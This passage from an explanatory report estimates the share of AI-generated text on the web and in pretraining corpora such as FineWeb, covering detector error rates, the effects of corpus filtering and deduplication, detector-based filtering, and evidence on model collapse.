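The classifier was trained and tested on 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had saved in 2014, along with copies of 1,172 such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites and missed 1.5% of the AI ones. With one page per site instead of 15, it missed 15% of the AI sites. Binoculars can therefore work well for whole sites even though it makes many mistakes on single pages.

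The method labelled 7.3% of 117,000 sites from Common Crawl as mostly AI-generated. He and colleagues dated each site by the earliest capture among its sampled pages. The share was 2.0% for sites dated to late 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for January to July 2026.

The fall after mid-2025 probably comes from the detector, Binoculars, missing AI-generated sites. After the website builder Wix changed its AI tool in September 2026, He and colleagues used it to make 67 test sites, and their method identified none of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When they replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, the method identified all 67 Wix sites. Such misses may also explain why Binoculars flagged so few of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged for Visokay and colleagues. Scoring 100,000 sites cost about $300 with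 Binoculars and would have cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, so He and colleagues kept Binoculars and treat their figures as minimums.

The figures also leave out most small sites. Of the 1.3 million sites in the initial sample, only 9% had the required 15 pages with enough English prose. A plumber's five-page website would be excluded even if a language model wrote all of it.

Money seems to be a common motive. About 80% of the mostly AI-generated sites from Common Crawl had a clear financial purpose, such as selling services or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of the other sites. Among 34,000 established sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had clearly more machine-like scores afterwards, compared with 1% when the researchers shuffled the page dates.

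He and colleagues also ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. In 44% of these searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-generated site, and these sites ranked only slightly lower than others. Graphite reports from a separate study that AI articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, because they concern different search services and count different things. Neither measures how often people read the pages.

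### Newspapers and social platforms

AI text is much less common in articles from some kinds of publisher than in the web's new articles as a whole. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of newspapers by Jenna Russell and others, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026). It covered 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. Graphite estimated that around 50% of all new English articles in the same year were mainly AI-generated. The audit counted any detected AI use, which should have made its figure higher than it would be under Graphite's narrower definition.

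Researchers know much less about social platforms, which the web estimates mostly omit. He et al. cite research that found AI text growing sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit. Medium and Quora carry longer pieces than most social networks, so those results may not apply to short posts. He et al. also cite an audit in which detectors produced many false positives on social media text. The share of posts flagged as AI-generated on such a platform could therefore be badly wrong unless researchers correct it using human-written posts from the same platform.

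### The forecast of 90% by 2026

The highest 2026 estimate of AI's share of online text is 50%, for new English articles. The most comprehensive is 24%, which covers pages in all languages and counts both AI-generated and AI-edited text. Both are far below the widely repeated forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which Axios attributes to a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency.

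"Online content" could also include images, video and social media posts, which these studies did not measure. But for the web pages they did measure, an AI-generated share of 90% by 2026 was never likely. Even if every page published after ChatGPT's release had been AI-generated, older pages would have had to fall to a tenth of the web within four years.

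## Estimating the AI-generated share of training corpora

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text called a pretraining corpus, much of which comes from Common Crawl. They discard most of what the crawler collects and add text from elsewhere, so the share of a corpus that contains AI text may differ from the estimated 24% of web pages that do. Because leading developers rarely publish their corpora, outsiders rely on open ones such as FineWeb, an English corpus that the AI company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013.

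### From crawl to corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how each processing step affected the corpus. Basic filters left 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and further filters left 15 trillion. The team did not measure the AI share after each step, but several steps probably raise it.

The first step extracts the main text from each page. For one 2019 snapshot, Common Crawl's text files contained about 254 billion tokens, while a program that removes menus and other boilerplate produced about 200 billion. If none of the extra text were AI-generated, a corpus with 20% AI text after boilerplate removal would have had 16% before it.

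FineWeb's language filter then keeps only English, which should also raise the AI-generated share, since AI text is more common on English pages than on others. Simple quality filters remove pages with many repeated lines or few complete sentences. Language models usually write complete, punctuated sentences, so their text should pass easily. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, had 35 models write YouTube comments and found that the comments survived the kind of curation developers apply to pretraining data.

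Even meaningless text can pass the filters used to build training corpora. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in a maze of meaningless machine-made pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl captured 36 of these pages in the crawls used for two FineWeb snapshots. A search of the snapshots found one of the pages, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent text from a language model should get through more often.

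Many developers also use a classifier to select pages that resemble a "high-quality" reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) notes that a language model may have written that reference set. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that, for the open corpus DCLM, the good examples included model-written answers to instructions and the bad examples were ordinary web text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another classifier with synthetic text among its good examples. Such classifiers may favour web pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

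Even a modest preference could matter, because these filters are strict. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, put the loss at 90% of the data for DCLM and for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. If a filter keeps AI pages *r* times as often as human ones, a share *p* becomes

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*)

Filtering can raise or lower the AI share of a corpus. Suppose 25% of pages contain AI text, and a filter keeps 15% of those pages and 8.3% of the others. The AI share rises to 37.5%. If the filter instead kept 5% of the AI pages and 11.7% of the others, the share would fall to 12.5%. In both cases it keeps about 10% of all pages. A filter for educational value could lower the share if it favoured university and government sites, where AI text is rarer.

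### Duplicates, old snapshots and other sources

A page that stays online appears in many snapshots, so older human pages can enter a corpus dozens of times. Suppose a corpus combines ten snapshots, with 90 human pages that appear in all ten and 10 AI pages that appear only in the last two. If duplicates across snapshots are kept, the corpus has 900 human copies and 20 AI copies, so the AI share is about 2%. Keeping only one copy of each page raises the share to 10%.

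Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, starting with the newest. This cut the oldest snapshots by as much as 90% and left 4 trillion tokens in total. Models trained on the result did little better than models trained on the text with its duplicates left in, so the team removed duplicates only within each snapshot. That choice kept more of the older text, which probably gave FineWeb a lower AI share.

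The order can matter too, because the method looks for near-duplicates. It compares sequences of five words, and two documents with a similarity of *s* match with probability

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The probability that the deduplication procedure matches two documents is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 92% at 0.8. If someone has a language model lightly edit an old page, the two versions may match, and a procedure that starts with the newest snapshot would then keep the edited one. Copies of a human article also match each other, so most are removed. A model prompted for the same article a thousand times can word it differently each time, so more of the AI versions remain.

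Old snapshots lower a corpus's overall AI share. Most of FineWeb's original 96 snapshots date from before ChatGPT, so FineWeb's AI share must be well below that of its newest snapshots. Developers also mix in books, Wikipedia, research papers and code, and may repeat some sources. If web text with a 25% AI share makes up 60% of a corpus, and other sources with a 5% share make up the rest, the overall share is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%.

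### Pages and words

Models learn from tokens, so a corpus's AI share should count words or tokens rather than pages. Visokay and colleagues give the AI share for three lengths of web page. The average word counts in this example are invented:

| Page length | Share of pages | Pages with AI text | Assumed average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 149 words | 21.2% | 15.2% | 100 |
| 150 to 299 words | 25.0% | 16.7% | 225 |
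| 300 words or more | 53.8% | 30.2% | 1,000 |

Per 100 pages, this makes about 61,500 words, of which about 17,500 are on pages with AI text. These pages therefore contain 28.4% of the words, although they make up 23.6% of the pages. The word share depends little on the assumed average length of long pages. It would be 27.5% at 600 words and 29.3% at 2,000.

The word share depends much more on whether AI pages and human pages in the same group are equally long. The longest group includes everything from 300-word blog posts to whole books. If its AI pages averaged 700 words and its human pages 1,130, the group's average would still be 1,000, but the word share would drop to 20.5%, below the page share. If models wrote only half of the words on pages with AI text, the 28.4% estimate would fall to 14.2%.

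### Direct evidence from corpora

Hugging Face's 2024 *FineWeb* report includes an early attempt to track AI text in a corpus. In each snapshot, it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until snapshot 2023-14, from early 2023, and then rose steeply.

The rise in these phrases is good evidence that AI text was reaching the corpus, but the AI share can't be calculated without knowing how often AI documents contain them. Suppose the proportion of documents with one of the phrases rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. If 5% of AI documents contain one, the AI share is (0.3 − 0.1) / (5 − 0.1) = 4%. If only 1% do, the share is 22%.

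The team also trained two models on text from each snapshot, 192 in all. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens. Models trained on the last few snapshots did well on benchmarks, so the AI text in those snapshots had not caused drastic harm. It may even have helped, but results had also varied between older snapshots for reasons the team could not explain.

More recent web studies come closer to measuring a training corpus because, before running a detector, they filter pages much as corpus builders do. He et al. started with 50 million pages that Common Crawl captured from 2020 to 2026. Only 32% had at least 200 tokens of English text, and 27% also passed the quality filter of the open corpus Dolma. Removing pages that mostly repeated text from the same site left 21% of the original pages. But their result is a share of sites, and converting it into a share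 of tokens requires knowing how much text each site supplies.

Their filters also made detection more accurate. On English pages of any length or quality, their method missed 13.7% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 1.7% of human ones. These error rates were about 9 and 14 times those with all the filters applied. AI text may therefore be easier to measure in a cleaned corpus than on the raw web.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole corpus at once. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases occur, and how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for each document. The corpus's score is the distance between these measurements and those of human text from before AI text was common, adjusted for how much human text normally varies. This score can rank corpora by how much AI text they seem to contain, but it is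 not a percentage. Legal text, clinical text and computer code are naturally repetitive, so the team had to calibrate the score separately for each. A simpler way of setting the threshold produced false positives at four times the intended rate. The tests were small and covered only English.

A random sample would be enough to estimate the AI-generated share of an open corpus. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram at about 30 pages a second. At that speed, scoring 10,000 documents takes less than six minutes and gives a margin of sampling error of at most one percentage point. Scoring all 443 million documents in the two FineWeb snapshots that the Nepenthes study searched would take about 170 days. Measuring the detector's error rates on documents that have passed the corpus's filters is harder, though running it on pre-2022 snapshots put through the same filters could give the false-positive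 rate.

### Text that developers add on purpose

Developers also use models to generate training text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) traces the practice from TinyStories, a set of model-written stories for training small models, to Microsoft's Phi models and to large collections of rephrased web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard part of training. Su and colleagues added rephrased text to Nemotron-CC partly because strict filters leave too little data for long training runs.

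A developer can count exactly the synthetic text it generated for its own corpus, and needs a detector only to estimate the AI-generated share of the text it took from the web. Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer generated 3 trillion and took 7 trillion from the web. If 20% of the web tokens are AI-generated, they add another 1.4 trillion, and the total AI share is 44%. An outsider who ran a detector on the finished corpus could not separate the developer's synthetic text from the AI-generated web text unless the developer had labelled the synthetic documents. The developer should therefore measure the web text before adding anything to it.

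### Filtering a corpus with a detector

A developer might want to remove AI text as well as measure it. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 25% of them AI-generated, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written documents. The developer deletes every document it flags. The table shows what remains if the detector catches 90% of AI documents, and if it catches only 36%, as Open Pangram did in a test on languages other than English.

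| | AI documents | Human documents | True AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250,000 | 750,000 | 25% |
| After filtering, 90% caught | 25,000 | 742,500 | 3.3% |
| After filtering, 36% caught | 160,000 | 742,500 | 17.7% |

In both cases, running the same detector again flags nothing, because the developer has deleted every document above its threshold. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives a negative share, since the remaining documents no longer have the error rates that the formula assumes. A developer can instead estimate the share before filtering and calculate what the filter left behind:

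remaining share = *p* × (1 − *Se*) / (*p* × (1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *FPR*))

Checking with a second detector helps, but the estimate can still be too low. Visokay and colleagues' tests on the RAID collection imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of all the AI texts but only 64% of those Open Pangram missed. If a developer filtered with Open Pangram, ran Pangram 4 on the remaining text and used the 87% detection rate to correct its results, the estimate would be about three-quarters of the true remaining share.

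False positives also do more harm in filtering than in counting, because the filter deletes the documents. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites earlier research showing that detectors can systematically misclassify text by particular groups of authors. At the threshold that Visokay and colleagues used, filtering with Open Pangram would remove more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages. A filter based on Binoculars could remove well-known texts that language models have memorised. A Binoculars-based method developed by He and colleagues classed a website hosting the Bible as mostly AI-generated.

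Myakala and colleagues also warn against removing too much text. In a small training test, they found no loss of accuracy from the AI text, so they could not show that removing it helped. Removing more than the AI-generated share risked harm.

Social scientists faced the same problem when they removed suspected bots before analysing what people had said. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test with 15% bots, Botometer flagged about 3,000 bots and 2,100 humans among 100,000 accounts. Deleting them all would have lowered the share of bots only to 12.6% (12,000 of the remaining 94,900 accounts), and Botometer would have flagged none of the bots that were left. The deletions could also have changed the opinions in the data, since Botometer flagged journalists and inactive users unusually often.

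Developers can also use a detector's scores to weight documents instead of deleting everything above a threshold. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, sampled training documents at random, giving more weight to those that looked human. Their detector was 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% on unfamiliar kinds. They repeatedly trained two small models on mixtures of human text and the models' own output. Training on the weighted samples prevented the decline that occurred with the whole mixture, and gave better results than perfect removal of the AI text. Part of the advantage over perfect removal may have come from training on more samples, since perfect removal left half of the documents in an evenly mixed pool.

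### What the share means for model collapse

Model collapse begins with the loss of rare material. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die rolled ten times. There is a 16% chance that none of the rolls is a 2, and if someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never land on 2 again. A language model trained on another model's output can lose rare facts and phrasings in the same way, and the next model trained on its output then has no chance to learn them.

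Theory and experiments disagree about how much AI text in a training corpus is harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If that held for real corpora, filtering would hardly help. Even a detector that caught 99% of AI text with no false positives would reduce the AI share of a corpus from 25% to about 0.3%, still above that threshold.

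Large experiments have been more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on known mixtures of web and synthetic text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from scratch, was less useful. Models trained on two-thirds textbook-style material did worse than those trained on web text alone, though models trained on one-third eventually did better.

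The kind of AI text in a corpus matters as well as the amount. Rephrased pages keep much of what people originally wrote, unlike textbooks that a model invents. A combined share of AI-edited and fully AI-generated pages does not show this difference. The way a model chooses its words also matters. Drayson and colleagues trained the small model SmolLM2 only on its predecessors' output. Over nine further rounds, its perplexity on human text rose from 13.4 to 14.8 when the models sampled words according to their probabilities, and to 90 when they always chose the most likely word.

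Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, and Drayson and colleagues tested many rounds but only with small models. Neither experiment reproduces the situation in which many developers train successive large models on web text partly generated by earlier models. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping plenty of human text in the training data. Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022 contain a large supply of it, but nothing about later events.
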